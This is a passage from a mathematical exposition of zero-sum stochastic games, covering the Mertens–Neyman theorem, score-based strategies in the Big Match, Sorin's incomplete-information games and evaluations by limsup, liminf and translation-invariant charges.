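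n‖wₙ − vₙ‖ ≤ (n−1)‖wₙ₋₁ − vₙ₋₁‖ + (n−1)‖wₙ − wₙ₋₁‖.

Summing these inequalities shows that ‖wₙ − vₙ‖ is at most 1/n times the sum of k‖wₖ₊₁ − wₖ‖ over k < n. By bounded variation, the differences ‖wₖ₊₁ − wₖ‖ have a finite sum, so this bound tends to 0.

In Renault's game, the ten-round value is about 0.749, and the discounted value at λ = 1/10 is about 0.760. Both tend to 1 as the number of rounds grows and λ tends to 0. Unlike the discounted values, the finite-horizon values of a stochastic game do not always have a series in fractional powers. In an example by Bewley and Kohlberg, vₙ behaves like (ln n)/n, which no series in fractional powers of 1/n can match.

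The convergence of these values does not settle whether Player 1 can secure their limit without knowing the length of the game, or whether he can secure it in the infinite game.

### The Mertens–Neyman theorem

Mertens and Neyman (1981), in *Stochastic games*, settled both questions. Let v(z) be the limit of the discounted values from the starting state z. For every finite stochastic game and every ε > 0, there are a strategy σ of Player 1, a strategy τ of Player 2 and a number N such that, from every starting state z:

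- if Player 1 uses σ, then E[liminf r̄ₙ] ≥ v(z) − ε, and E[r̄ₙ] ≥ v(z) − ε for every n ≥ N, whatever Player 2 does;
- if Player 2 uses τ, then E[limsup r̄ₙ] ≤ v(z) + ε, and E[r̄ₙ] ≤ v(z) + ε for every n ≥ N, whatever Player 1 does.

Each player thus has a single strategy that is uniform ε-optimal and also meets the more demanding of his two limit criteria.

The value is the same whether the players evaluate each stream by its liminf, its limsup, or any rule that yields a number between the two. Player 1 can secure at least v(z) − ε with σ, since his payoff is never below the liminf, and Player 2 can hold him to at most v(z) + ε with τ, since the payoff is never above the limsup. As ε is arbitrary, the value is v(z).

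In their 1982 announcement of the theorem, Mertens and Neyman note that Monash had independently announced a weaker result in 1979. In his version, the round from which the expected average is good may depend on Player 2's strategy, so Player 2 can delay it, as in the example with the button.

### A score that sets the discount rate

Player 1's strategy is easiest to describe when the discounted values do not depend on λ, as in the Big Match. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and ε is at most 0.1. Player 1 chooses a number S ≥ 1/ε and keeps a *score*, which starts at s₁ = S and never falls below S. Let zₜ be the state in round t.

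- In round t, he sets the discount rate λₜ = 1/sₜ² and plays a mixed action that is optimal for this rate in the current state.
- After receiving rₜ and seeing the next state zₜ₊₁, he updates the score to

sₜ₊₁ = max{S, sₜ + rₜ − v(zₜ₊₁) + 4ε}.

The score changes each round by his payoff, minus the value of the state that play has just reached, plus 4ε. Good payoffs raise his score, and the higher it is, the less weight he gives to the present.

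In a live Big Match, a safe round adds 1/2 + 4ε to the score and an unsafe round adds −1/2 + 4ε. Player 1 stops with probability λ/(1+λ) = 1/(s²+1). The following table uses ε = 0.01 and S = 100.

| Player 2's declarations so far | Score | Stopping probability in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 1 in 10,001 |
| 1,000 safe | 640 | 1 in 409,601 |
| 1,000 safe, then 1,000 unsafe | 180 | 1 in 32,401 |
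| 1,000 safe, then 2,000 unsafe | 100 | 1 in 10,001 |

The stopping probability falls with the square of the score, as in the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy. That strategy is certain to stop when its counter reaches 0, but here the score can stay at S for a long time while Player 1 receives poor payoffs. The proof therefore has to bound the number of such rounds.

In games with several non-absorbing states, Player 1's target changes with the state. If play moves from a state with value 0.8 to one with value 0.3, he needs to average only 0.3 from then on to keep his score steady. But he must not let such drops happen too often, because they lower what he can earn later.

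Optimal play for the current discount rate controls these drops. If Player 1's action is optimal for λ in state zₜ, then λE[rₜ] + (1−λ)E[v(zₜ₊₁)] ≥ v(zₜ), where both expectations take the past as given. Rearranging gives

v(zₜ) − E[v(zₜ₊₁)] ≤ λ·E[rₜ − v(zₜ₊₁)].

The expected drop in value is therefore at most λ times the expected excess of the payoff over the target. In a safe round of the Big Match, for example, the risk of stopping wrongly lowers the expected value by 1/(2(s²+1)), which is exactly λ times the expected excess.

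### How one inequality gives both guarantees

Consider the quantity Yₜ = v(zₜ) − 1/sₜ. When an excess payoff raises the score, 1/s becomes smaller, and this offsets the possible drop in v. To see that the two effects match, write s and s′ for the old and new scores. Since λ = 1/s²,

1/s − 1/s′ = λ(s′ − s) − λ(s′ − s)²/s′.

The score changes by at most 1 + 4ε in one round, and S is at least 1/ε, so the last term is at most 2ελ. By the update rule, s′ − s is at least rₜ − v(zₜ₊₁) + 4ε. Combining this with the bound on the expected drop in value gives

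E[Yₜ₊₁] − Yₜ ≥ 4ελₜ − 2ελₜ = 2ελₜ,

where the expectation again takes the past as given. Yₜ is therefore a *submartingale*, a process whose expected next value is never below its current value.

It follows that E[v(zₜ)] ≥ Y₁ ≥ v(z₁) − ε at every stage, so Player 2 cannot lower the expected value of the current state by more than ε. Since Yₜ starts at −ε or higher and never exceeds 1, its expected total rise is at most 1 + ε, which limits the expected sum of the discount rates to 1/ε. Each stage with the score at S contributes 1/S² to this sum, so the expected number of such stages over the infinite game is at most S²/ε.

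The update rule also links the payoffs to the score:

rₜ ≥ v(zₜ₊₁) + (sₜ₊₁ − sₜ) − 4ε,

except that the payoff can be lower by up to 1 when the new score is S. Let Fₙ be the number of times that the new score is S in the first n rounds. When we add up the inequalities, the intermediate scores cancel, and the last score is at least as high as the first. Hence

r̄ₙ ≥ (average of v(z₂), …, v(zₙ₊₁)) − 4ε − Fₙ/n.

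Taking expectations gives the uniform guarantee:

E[r̄ₙ] ≥ v(z₁) − 5ε − S²/(εn).

The expected average payoff is at least v(z₁) − 6ε against every opponent from round S²/ε² on. With ε = 0.01 and S = 100, this bound is 0.44 in the Big Match from round 100 million on. The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy with N = 9 guarantees the same amount from round 450, but it works only in the Big Match.

For the liminf, we follow individual plays. A bounded submartingale converges with probability 1, so Yₜ has a limit Y∞, whose expectation is at least Y₁. The sum of the discount rates has a finite expectation, so with probability 1 the rates tend to 0 and the score tends to infinity. Therefore 1/sₜ disappears in the limit, v(zₜ) converges to Y∞, and the score returns to S only finitely often. The lower bound on r̄ₙ then gives liminf r̄ₙ ≥ Y∞ − 4ε, and

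E[liminf r̄ₙ] ≥ v(z₁) − 5ε.

Since the number of states is finite, v(zₜ) can converge only if it eventually stops changing. Play may still move between states forever, but from some round on, all the states it visits have the same value.

Player 1 can make the errors as small as he likes by starting with a smaller ε. Player 2 obtains his two guarantees from the same construction with the signs of the payoffs reversed.

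### Where bounded variation enters

In most games, the discounted values depend on λ, so the target changes whenever Player 1 changes the discount rate. This adds a term v_λ′(zₜ₊₁) − v_λ(zₜ₊₁) to the change in Yₜ, where λ and λ′ are the old and new rates. The margin in the inequality above is only 2ελ, so the added term must be small compared with λ.

In Renault's version of the proof, Player 1 achieves this by changing the rate more slowly where the values are sensitive to it. Let ψ be a function such that v_λ and v_λ′ differ by at most the integral of ψ between λ and λ′. Player 1 uses the discount rate y when his score is

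D(y) = 1/√y + (12/ε)·∫ ψ(u)/u du,

where the integral runs from y to some small fixed λ₀. The first term alone gives the rule λ = 1/s². Because of the second term, the score must move further to change the rate by a given amount. One round then shifts the target by at most ελ, which is less than the margin.

This slower adjustment affects the other part of Yₜ. In place of 1/s, the proof now subtracts

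φ(λ) = ∫ D(y) dy − λD(λ),

where the integral runs from 0 to λ. For D(y) = 1/√y, this equals √λ, which is again 1/s. At the start of play, φ is part of Player 1's possible loss, so it has to be small. It tends to 0 with λ if D has a finite integral near 0. Reversing the order of integration shows that the second term of D contributes (12/ε)·∫ψ(u)du to the integral from 0 to λ₀. This is finite because the total movement of the discounted values is finite. Bewley and Kohlberg's series allows ψ(u) = C·u^(1/K − 1) for some constant C, whose integral from 0 to λ₀ is CK·λ₀^(1/K).

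The 1982 announcement describes a version in which Player 1 fixes the discount rate at the start of each block of rounds, plays optimally for it throughout the block, and updates his score only at the end. The target is the limit value v, which does not depend on λ, but optimal play for λ guarantees v_λ rather than v. By the series, the two differ by at most Bλ^(1−ρ) for some constants B and ρ < 1. Replacing one by the other at both ends of a block therefore introduces an error of at most 2Bλ^(1−ρ).

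If ρ is positive, a single round's tolerance of δλ would be too small to cover this loss. Mertens and Neyman therefore use blocks of about ℓ·λ^(−ρ) rounds, with ℓ at least 2B/δ, so that the tolerances in a block add up to at least 2Bλ^(1−ρ). In the Big Match, ρ is 0, so the blocks can have a constant length. In Renault's game, ρ is 1/2, so a block at the discount rate 1/10,000 lasts about 100ℓ rounds.

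Mertens, Neyman and Rosenberg point out that the proof does not need the exact discounted values. Any family of numbers w_λ(z) with bounded variation works if, for every small λ, Player 1 can secure at least w_λ(z) in the one-round game with continuation values w_λ. He can then guarantee the limit of w_λ(z) in the long run. In an absorbing game, they use v − ε for the live state at every λ. This guess is too low by Rosenberg and Sorin's test, so the one-round condition holds for small λ. It also has no variation, because it is constant in λ. The rule λ = 1/s² therefore works in every absorbing game, including Renault's. The argument also covers absorbing games with compact, possibly infinite action sets, to which Bewley and Kohlberg's algebra does not apply.

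### Absorbing games by approachability

Kwon and colleagues found a different strategy for absorbing games, in which Player 1 needs only two mixed actions, one risky and one cautious. The risky action is optimal for some small fixed discount rate λ, and the cautious one is a limit of optimal actions as the discount rate tends to 0. At each stage t, he plays the risky action with a varying probability aₜ and the cautious one otherwise. In the Big Match, the cautious action is to continue, and the risky one is to stop with probability p = λ/(1+λ).

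To choose the weights, they use Blackwell's theory of *approachability*. The theory concerns a player who receives a vector of outcomes in each round and wants the average vector to approach a target set, whatever his opponent does. In an absorbing game, the vector has two entries, one for the permanent payoffs and one for the payoffs while the game is live. Player 1 wants both to be at least the value.

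If we subtract 1/2 from all payoffs in the Big Match, the accumulated shortfall A in permanent payoffs is half of L − W, the probability of a wrong stop so far minus that of a right one. The other entry, B, adds up the shortfall in live rounds, weighted by the probability that the game is still live. It gives less weight to rounds in which aₜ is close to its upper limit μₜ = ε·t^(−3/4). Apart from a small correction, the rule for the weight is

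aₜ = μₜ · μₜB/(μₜB + pA),

where Player 1 replaces A or B by 0 if it is negative, and sets aₜ = 0 if neither is positive. He takes more risk when live payoffs have been poor, and less when wrong stops have become too likely.

A wrong stop is permanent, so the total A must always stay small, but live payoffs may fall short repeatedly as long as the average of B per round becomes small. In Blackwell's original theory, distance is measured the same way in every round. Kwon and colleagues let the measure change over time so that the two entries can shrink at different speeds. Because the squares of the limits μₜ have a finite sum, A stays at or below 3ε at every stage. The average of B is at most 3ε from round 1/ε⁴ on.

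The proof shows that Player 1 can uniformly guarantee the limsup of v_λ as λ tends to 0 and, with the roles exchanged, that Player 2 can hold him to the liminf. The two must therefore be equal, so the proof does not need to assume that the discounted values converge. Kwon and colleagues prove only the uniform guarantee, and their explicit deadline is very late. For a guarantee of 0.4 in the Big Match, it is more than 10³⁰ rounds, whereas the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy with N = 9 needs 90.

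### Games in which stationary strategies are enough

Both players have optimal stationary strategies for the long-run average in two large classes of finite games: games with *perfect information*, in which at most one player has a choice in each state, and *irreducible* games. Neyman credits the first result to Liggett and Lippman (1969) and the second to Hoffman and Karp (1966). A game is irreducible if there is one set of states such that, whichever pure stationary strategies the players use, play eventually stays in that set and keeps visiting every state in it.

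A stationary strategy of Player 1 guarantees the same amount under the limsup, the liminf and the expected average over a long horizon. Once Player 1 commits to such a strategy, Player 2 faces a finite stochastic game in which he alone makes decisions. The Mertens–Neyman theorem applies to this game too, and its value is the lowest payoff to which Player 2 can hold Player 1 under each of the three criteria. In the Big Match, this amount is 0 for every stationary strategy.

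With perfect information, stationary strategies suffice because no player needs to randomise. Only one player has a choice in each state, so both players have pure optimal stationary strategies in the discounted game. There are only finitely many pairs of such strategies, and each pair's discounted payoff is a rational function of λ. Two different rational functions can cross only finitely often, so one pair remains optimal for all sufficiently small λ. This pair is also optimal for the long-run average.

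In an irreducible game, the long-run average does not depend on the starting state, so no mistake has permanent consequences. The average also changes continuously with the players' stationary strategies. If we take optimal strategies for the discounted games and let the discount rate tend to 0, any limiting strategy is therefore optimal for the long-run average. This fails in the Big Match, where the optimal stopping probability tends to 0 with the discount rate. Against an opponent who always declares unsafe, Player 1's long-run average is 1 for every positive stopping probability but 0 when that probability is exactly 0.

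### Strategies that vary with time preferences

The Mertens–Neyman strategy is nearly optimal for all sufficiently patient players at once. In 2026, Neyman extended this kind of robustness to all time preferences, patient or not, whose weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … add up to 1. He measures the distance between two preferences as the largest difference between their weights in any round.

He proves that, in every finite stochastic game and for every ε > 0, Player 1 can assign an ε-optimal strategy to each preference so that the strategy varies uniformly continuously with the preference. Two strategies are close if they lead to nearly the same probabilities for every event, whatever the opponent does. Each strategy remains nearly optimal for all preferences within some fixed distance δ of its own. The value of the game also varies uniformly continuously with the preference.

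Exactly optimal strategies do not have this property. Neyman gives a one-player example in which the player chooses once between receiving 1 now and 0 forever after, or 0 now and 1 forever after. The first choice is worth w₁ and the second 1 − w₁, so the optimal choice switches abruptly at w₁ = 1/2. A player who accepts a loss of up to 0.01 can instead raise the probability of taking the immediate payoff steadily from 0 at w₁ = 0.46 to 1 at w₁ = 0.54.

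The Big Match shows the same problem for patient players. Each round's weight differs by less than 0.001 between a game of a thousand rounds and a game of a million rounds. Yet if Player 2 always declares safe, the optimal strategy for the shorter game stops within a thousand rounds with probability 0.999, while the optimal strategy for the longer game stops that early with probability 0.001. Neyman's ε-optimal strategies for the two games can therefore be close to each other only if at least one of them differs greatly from the optimal Markov strategy for its game. The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy with N = 49, for example, is within 0.04 of optimal in both games.

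Neyman's proof combines the Mertens–Neyman theorem with a compactness argument. As the horizon grows, every weight tends to 0, so the preferences have no limit among weights that add up to 1. He adds limit points whose weights add up to less than 1 and assigns the missing weight to the infinitely distant future. The enlarged set is compact, and for each point in it, one strategy works for all preferences near that point. When some of the weight lies in the distant future, Player 1 can play the early rounds as a finite game that ends with a payoff that depends on the state reached, and then switch to a uniform ε-optimal strategy.

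By compactness, finitely many of these strategies cover all preferences. Player 1 draws one of them at random before play begins, with probabilities that change continuously with his preference. Every strategy he might draw is ε-optimal for that preference, so the mixture is ε-optimal too. The same method would fail for Nash equilibria in non-zero-sum games, because a mixture of approximate equilibria need not be an approximate equilibrium.

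In games with perfect information and in irreducible games, Markov strategies are enough for this robustness. In general, Player 1 must also respond to past play, as in the Big Match. Neyman's theorem extends to infinite games if and only if there is an amount v such that, for every ε > 0, Player 1 can uniformly guarantee v − ε and Player 2 can hold him to at most v + ε whenever the first weight is small enough.

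## Evaluations that change the value of the game

In a finite stochastic game, every evaluation between the liminf and the limsup of the running average gives the same value. Other evaluations can raise the value of the Big Match from 1/2 to 1, lower it to 0, or leave the game without a value. With infinitely many states, the limsup and liminf can give different values. A uniform value may not exist when one player has information the other lacks.

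### Limsup and liminf without averaging

Instead of averaging, one can take the limsup or liminf of the stage payoffs r₁, r₂, … themselves. If all payoffs are 0 or 1, the limsup is 1 when Player 1 receives 1 infinitely often, and the liminf is 1 only when he receives 0 finitely often. For every stream,

liminf rₜ ≤ liminf r̄ₙ ≤ limsup r̄ₙ ≤ limsup rₜ,

so the values of a game come in the same order.

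The repeated game of Odd and Even has a different value under each of three evaluations. If Player 1 tosses a fair coin in every round, he receives 1 infinitely often with probability 1, so the limsup value is 1. If Player 2 does the same, Player 1 receives 0 infinitely often with probability 1, so the liminf value is 0. The value for the running average is 1/2.

The Big Match has the same three values, although Player 1 has to be more careful because he cannot undo a wrong stop. For the limsup, Flesch and colleagues (2018) use a strategy in which his stopping probability depends only on the number of safe rounds so far. One version is the Blackwell–Ferguson rule with starting value N, except that the counter stays the same after an unsafe round instead of falling.

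If every round were safe, the probability that Player 1 ever stops would be 1/(N+1), so against any opponent he stops in a safe round with probability at most 1/(N+1). Suppose he never stops in a safe round. If Player 2 declares infinitely many rounds safe, Player 1 either stops in an unsafe round or receives 1 infinitely often. If Player 2 declares only finitely many rounds safe, the counter eventually stays at one level, and Player 1 is certain to stop in an unsafe round. The strategy therefore guarantees N/(N+1), which is 0.99 for N = 99.

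Under the running average, the same strategy guarantees Player 1 nothing. Player 2 can declare M rounds safe and then only one round in every K. The counter stays at each later level for K rounds, so the probability that Player 1 stops in an unsafe round after the switch is less than (K−1)/(N+M). With K = 100 and N + M = 9,900, this bound is 0.01. If Player 1 never stops, he receives 1 infinitely often, but his running average tends to 0.01. His expected limsup of the running average is therefore at most 0.02, and Player 2 can make it as small as he likes.

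When the payoff is the liminf of the stage payoffs, Player 2 can declare each round unsafe with a small probability p. If Player 1 never stops, he receives 0 infinitely often. If he stops, the round is unsafe with probability p. His expected liminf is therefore at most p, and the value is 0. This strategy would be bad for Player 2 under the running average, because Player 1 could average 1 − p by always continuing.

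Player 1 has no optimal strategy for the limsup, by the same argument as for averages, and Player 2 has none for the liminf. If Player 2 ever makes an unsafe declaration with positive probability, Player 1 can stop in that round and get an expected payoff above 0. If Player 2 never does, Player 1 can continue forever and get 1.

Flesch and colleagues prove that if a player in a finite stochastic game has an optimal strategy for the limsup of the stage payoffs, he also has a stationary optimal strategy. Under the running average, having an optimal strategy guarantees only that he has an optimal Markov strategy.

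Their construction again uses the one-round game in which the payoff is the value of the next state. In each state, Player 1 plays an optimal mixed action of this game that gives positive probability to every action used in some optimal mixed action. If Player 2 replies with a stationary strategy, play eventually settles in a set of states and keeps returning to each of them. Every pair of actions with positive probability in these states then occurs infinitely often, so the limsup is the highest of their payoffs. Since a high payoff that keeps recurring counts fully however rare it is, Player 1 loses nothing by giving positive probability to more of these optimal actions.

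The earlier variant of the Big Match, in which play goes on after a stop in a safe round, shows the difference. Its value is 1 under both evaluations. To play optimally for the running average, Player 1 has to stop less and less often, but for the limsup of the stage payoffs he can toss a fair coin in every round to decide whether to stop. If Player 2 declares infinitely many rounds safe, Player 1 continues in infinitely many of them unless he first stops in an unsafe round. If Player 2 declares only finitely many rounds safe, all late rounds are unsafe, and Player 1 is certain to stop in one.

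In the Big Match itself, where Player 1 has no optimal strategy, the construction tells him to continue forever.

For the liminf of the stage payoffs, Flesch and colleagues need a stronger assumption, that Player 1 has a strategy that remains optimal after every history. He then has one that depends only on the current state and on the state and actions of the previous round. In 2018 they left open whether it is enough to assume an ordinary optimal strategy, and whether a stationary optimal strategy must then exist. Secchi had already proved, however, that Player 1 always has a stationary ε-optimal strategy for this evaluation.

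### Infinitely many states

Even with averaging, the limsup and liminf can give different values if there are infinitely many states, as in the earlier example of a line of states whose payoffs form the factorial stream. The n-round values vₙ oscillate in that example. In other games, vₙ stays high at every horizon, but the player may still be unable to secure anything in the infinite game.

Renault adapts an example from Lehrer and Sorin in which a single player makes a single decision. The player chooses a speed y between 0 and 1, then moves at that speed along a track from position 0 to position 1. He receives 1 per round in the middle third of the track, 0 in the first and last quarters, and intermediate payoffs in between. Once he reaches position 1, he stays there forever.

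If he knows that the game will last n ≥ 2 rounds, he can choose the speed that takes him to position 2/3 in the last round. He then spends at least half of the rounds in the middle third, so vₙ is at least 1/2 for every n ≥ 2. For n = 101, he moves at speed 1/150 and earns at least 51 points. If the game then continues to round 10,000, he has at most 75 points, an average below 0.01. Every positive speed eventually takes him past the middle third, and speed 0 leaves him at the start, so the running average tends to 0 in every play. The limsup and liminf values are therefore both 0.

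In this example, the finite-horizon values do not converge uniformly over starting states. If the player starts at speed y, the value tends to 0 as the horizon grows, but he can still average about 1/2 over roughly 2/(3y) rounds, which grows without bound as y shrinks. In 1987 Mertens asked whether a uniform value must exist if vₙ converges uniformly over all states. Monderer and Sorin in 1993, and Lehrer and Monderer in 1994, showed that it need not.

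The following one-player problem shows how this can happen. The player's *rate* starts at 1. At any time he can choose a positive integer j and lower his rate by 1/j, as long as it does not become negative. He then receives 0 for 2ʲ rounds, followed by his new rate in each of the next j·2ʲ rounds. After that he receives 0 until he chooses again. If he chooses again earlier, he loses the remaining payoffs from his previous choice.

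For a known horizon n, he can take the smallest j for which j·2ʲ is at least n.

| Horizon n | Choice of j | Rounds with payoff 0 | New rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.900 | 0.808 |
| 1 million | 16 | 65,536 | 0.938 | 0.876 |
| 1 billion | 26 | 67 million | 0.962 | 0.897 |
| 1 trillion | 35 | 34 billion | 0.971 | 0.938 |

With this j, the waiting rounds make up less than 2/(j−1) of the horizon, so if the player's current rate is x, the n-round value is at least x − 1/j − 2/(j−1). It is never more than x, because the rate cannot rise. Since j depends only on n, vₙ converges to x uniformly over all states. At the initial state, the limit is 1.

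Yet every play has liminf 0. Suppose the player wants an average of at least c > 0 after 2ˢ rounds. A choice j ≥ s has not earned any points by then, since its waiting time is too long. He can make at most J choices numbered up to J, because each uses at least 1/J of his rate, and together they earn at most J²·2ᴶ points. If J = s − 2·log₂s − log₂(1/c), this total is less than c·2ˢ. He therefore needs a choice between J and s, which uses more than 1/s of his rate.

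The same holds for every large s. We can pick infinitely many values of s, about 2·log₂s apart, for which these ranges do not overlap. Since the sum of 1/(s·log s) is infinite, the player's rate would have to fall by an infinite total amount to keep his average above c at all these horizons, but it can fall by only 1 in total. Randomising does not help, because the expected total fall cannot exceed 1 either.

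A high limsup is much easier to secure than a high liminf. The player can make choices that grow so fast that his total loss is small and each stretch of payoff 1 is far longer than all the play before it. His running average then comes close to 1 infinitely often, so the limsup value is 1, while the liminf value is 0.

Mertens and Neyman's proof requires the total movement of the values to be finite, measured by the largest change in any state. That condition fails here. A player with n paid rounds left receives his full rate over n rounds, but over 2n rounds he loses an amount of order 1/log n. These losses sum to infinity over n = 2, 4, 8, ….

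Renault also finds conditions that exclude such examples. In a one-player problem with finitely many states, a uniform value always exists, even if the player has infinitely many actions. With infinitely many states, it exists if, for any given distance, some finite set of states comes within that distance of every state, payoffs are uniformly continuous in the state, and transitions are *non-expansive*. Transitions are non-expansive if, for every move from one state, there is a move from any other state that leaves the two resulting states no farther apart than the original two. The track violates this condition because two players who start at position 0 with slightly different speeds drift apart.

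### When one player has extra information

So far both players have known the payoffs of the game. In 1984, Sorin, in *"Big Match" with Lack of Information on one Side (Part I)*, studied games in which only Player 1 knows them. In one of his examples, a fair coin lands heads or tails before play begins, and only Player 1 learns the result. The payoffs are

| | Heads, safe | Heads, unsafe | Tails, safe | Tails, unsafe |
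|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 0 this round | 0 this round | 1 this round | 0 this round |
| **Stop** | 0 forever | 1 forever | 0 forever | 0 forever |

Player 1 can earn only by stopping in an unsafe round if the coin lands heads, and only by continuing in safe rounds if it lands tails. Both players see all actions, but Player 2 does not see the payoffs.

Suppose both players know that the game lasts n rounds. On tails, Player 1 never stops. On heads, he randomly chooses a stopping round before play, picking the round with k rounds left, including that round, with probability 1/k. He assigns these probabilities from k = n downward until they sum to 1, reducing the last one if necessary.

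Until the stopping probabilities are used up, each full round adds 1/2 to Player 1's expected total. If Player 2 declares the round unsafe, Player 1 stops with overall probability 1/(2k) and earns k points. If Player 2 declares it safe, the coin shows tails with probability 1/2 and Player 1 earns one point. Once the probabilities are used up, Player 2 can declare all remaining rounds unsafe.

The plan therefore covers about m rounds, where

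1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/(n−m+1) ≈ 1.

For large n, the left side is close to ln(n/(n−m)), so m is close to (1 − 1/e)·n, and the average payoff tends to

(1 − 1/e)/2 ≈ 0.316.

No other schedule does better. A planned stopping probability above 1/k gains nothing, because Player 2 can declare that round safe. The same probability also yields more expected points when more rounds remain. Sorin proves that Player 1 loses nothing by using only such fixed schedules when the length is known. The value of the game is therefore 0.5 for one round, 0.375 for two, 0.331 for ten and 0.318 for a hundred.

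Player 2 holds him to this amount by declaring unsafe more often as the end approaches. In a long game, Player 2 starts with probability 1/e and raises it in inverse proportion to the number of rounds left. A stop on heads is then worth the same in every round until the probability reaches 1, and less after that.

Player 2 cannot do this if he does not know the length. He can keep the expected payoff to at most 1/2 at every stage by tossing a fair coin in every round, but no strategy gives him a lower uniform bound. Suppose Player 1 knows Player 2's strategy, and let q be the least upper bound of the probabilities with which Player 2 declares a round unsafe in a live game. Player 1 tosses a fair coin once, before play begins. On heads, he waits for a round in which this probability is nearly q and stops. On tails, he always continues and expects at least 1 − q in every round. His expected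 payoff is therefore at least nearly q/2 + (1−q)/2 = 1/2 in every round from the stopping round on.

Player 1, however, can uniformly guarantee 0.316 without knowing the length. On tails he again never stops. On heads he secretly draws a threshold z between 1/e and 1, so that z is at most y with probability 1 + ln y for each y in that range. He then follows strategies like Blackwell and Ferguson's for a rising series of thresholds, but actually stops only when he reaches z. Up to small errors, the stopping round is then unsafe with probability at least z, and the share of unsafe rounds cannot stay above z for long unless he stops.

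Player 2's best reply is to raise the frequency of unsafe rounds slowly to some level y. If y is at least 1/e, Player 1 stops on heads for every threshold z up to y and earns about z. Since z has density 1/z, his expected payoff on heads is y − 1/e. On tails his average is 1 − y. The mean is (1 − 1/e)/2 for every such y. If y is below 1/e, he earns nothing on heads but at least 1 − 1/e on tails.

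He cannot uniformly guarantee more, because vₙ tends to the same number. The players' best uniform guarantees are therefore 0.316 and 0.5, and the game has no uniform value even though its finite-horizon values converge. This limit also could not occur in a finite stochastic game with whole-number payoffs, rational transition probabilities and known states. Bewley and Kohlberg's theory implies that the limit in such a game is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and (1 − 1/e)/2 is not.

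In the games of Sorin's *"Big Match" with Lack of Information on One Side (Part II)*, the uninformed Player 2 decides when the game stops. Let p be the probability of heads and u(p) the value if neither player knew the result of the toss. Then vₙ converges to the value at p of the *concave envelope* of u, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Player 1 can uniformly guarantee this limit but no more.

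Player 1 reaches the concave envelope by using only part of his information. For example, he can let his early actions depend on the coin so that Player 2's estimate of p moves to one of two new values, and then ignore the coin for the rest of the game. To limit Player 1 to the concave envelope, Player 2 waits, without ending the game, until Player 1's actions reveal almost nothing new. From then on, Player 1 plays almost as if he did not know the coin. Waiting does not hurt Player 2 in the long run, because he alone can end the game.

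When the informed player decides when to stop, he can do better than this. In the example with the fair coin, if Player 1 ignored the result, he would face the Big Match with all payoffs halved, so u(1/2) is 1/4. The function u(p) = p(1−p) is already concave, so concavifying it does not raise this value, but Player 1 can guarantee 0.316.

Sorin shows that Player 2's best uniform bound also exists when Player 2 controls the stopping. This bound can again be higher than Player 1's guarantee, so these games may have no uniform value either.

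### Weights that are only finitely additive

In an infinite game, one might want to give all rounds equal weight, but no ordinary probability distribution does this, since infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1. A *charge* can do it. It assigns each set of rounds a weight between 0 and 1, with weight 1 for the set of all rounds. The weight of a union of finitely many disjoint sets is the sum of their weights, but this need not hold for infinitely many sets.

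A charge is *translation-invariant* if shifting a set by one round does not change its weight. Every finite set then has weight 0, while the odd and even rounds have weight 1/2 each. The payoff of a stream of zeros and ones is the weight of the rounds with payoff 1, and the definition extends to other bounded streams by approximation. In a game, the charge applies to the stream of expected stage payoffs.

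This is the same as taking a Banach limit of the stage payoffs. Depending on how the charge distributes weight over time, the result can lie outside the range between the liminf and limsup of the running averages, whereas a Banach limit of those averages always lies within it.

To build a translation-invariant charge, one can take longer and longer intervals of consecutive rounds and define the charge of a set as the limit of the share of each interval that belongs to it. If the shares do not converge, one can use an *ultrafilter* to select a limit. An ultrafilter classifies every set of positive integers as large or small. A set is large exactly when its complement is small, finite sets are small, the intersection of two large sets is large, and any set that contains a large set is large. The selected limit is the number L such that, for every δ > 0, the set of indices n for which the nth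 share is within δ of L is large.

If the intervals are 1 to n for n = 1, 2, …, the resulting charge equals the limit of the running average whenever that limit exists. The charge can differ from this limit if the intervals are windows far from the start, such as rounds N³ + 1 to N³ + N. These windows contain only 4,950 of the first million rounds, and their share of all rounds so far tends to 0, but their union has weight 1 under the charge built from them. A stream with payoff 0 in the windows and 1 everywhere else has a running average that tends to 1, but its value under this charge is 0.

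Neyman distinguishes these charges from *patient valuations*, which give no weight to any finite set of stages and under which money is worth at least as much if it comes earlier. The charge on the distant windows is not patient, because under it money can be worth more if it comes later. Every patient valuation is translation-invariant, and the same Mertens–Neyman strategies are ε-optimal for all of them.

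This difference does not arise in one-player problems with finitely many states and actions. Neyman considers a stationary strategy that is optimal at every sufficiently small discount rate. If the long-run value is v, the strategy's expected total payoff over any N consecutive rounds is within a constant of Nv, and no other strategy can exceed Nv by more than a constant over those rounds. The stationary strategy is therefore optimal under every translation-invariant charge. The same robustness holds in games where both players have stationary ε-optimal strategies for the long-run average, including games with perfect information and irreducible games.

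#### Long unsafe windows in the Big Match

In the Big Match, Player 2 can still hold Player 1 to exactly 1/2 under every charge by tossing a fair coin. But Neyman proves in his 2026 paper that no strategy of Player 1 guarantees a positive payoff against all translation-invariant charges at once. For every strategy σ and every δ > 0, some fixed sequence of declarations and some translation-invariant charge give Player 1 less than δ.

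For a given sequence of declarations, let W be the probability that Player 1 ever stops in an unsafe round and S the probability that he never stops. In late rounds, his expected stage payoff is close to W + S if the round is safe and to W if it is unsafe. The early rounds have no weight, so his payoff under a translation-invariant charge μ is

W + S·μ(safe rounds).

Neyman draws the sequence at random to make both terms small. Each round is unsafe with a small probability p, independently of the others. Player 1's decision to stop can depend on past declarations but not on the current one, so whenever he stops, the round is unsafe with probability p. The expectation of W is therefore at most p. If p = δ/2, Markov's inequality implies that W is at least δ with probability at most 1/2.

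A random sequence of this kind also contains runs of unsafe rounds of every length. If the rounds are divided into blocks of N, each block is entirely unsafe with positive probability pᴺ, independently of the others, so with probability 1 infinitely many blocks are entirely unsafe. For p = 0.005 and N = 10, Player 2 waits about 10²³ blocks on average for such a block, but the windows used for the charge can come as late as necessary.

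So with probability at least 1/2, the sequence satisfies W < δ and contains an unsafe window of every length. We fix one such sequence and build μ from its unsafe windows. The safe rounds then have weight 0, and Player 1's payoff is W < δ.

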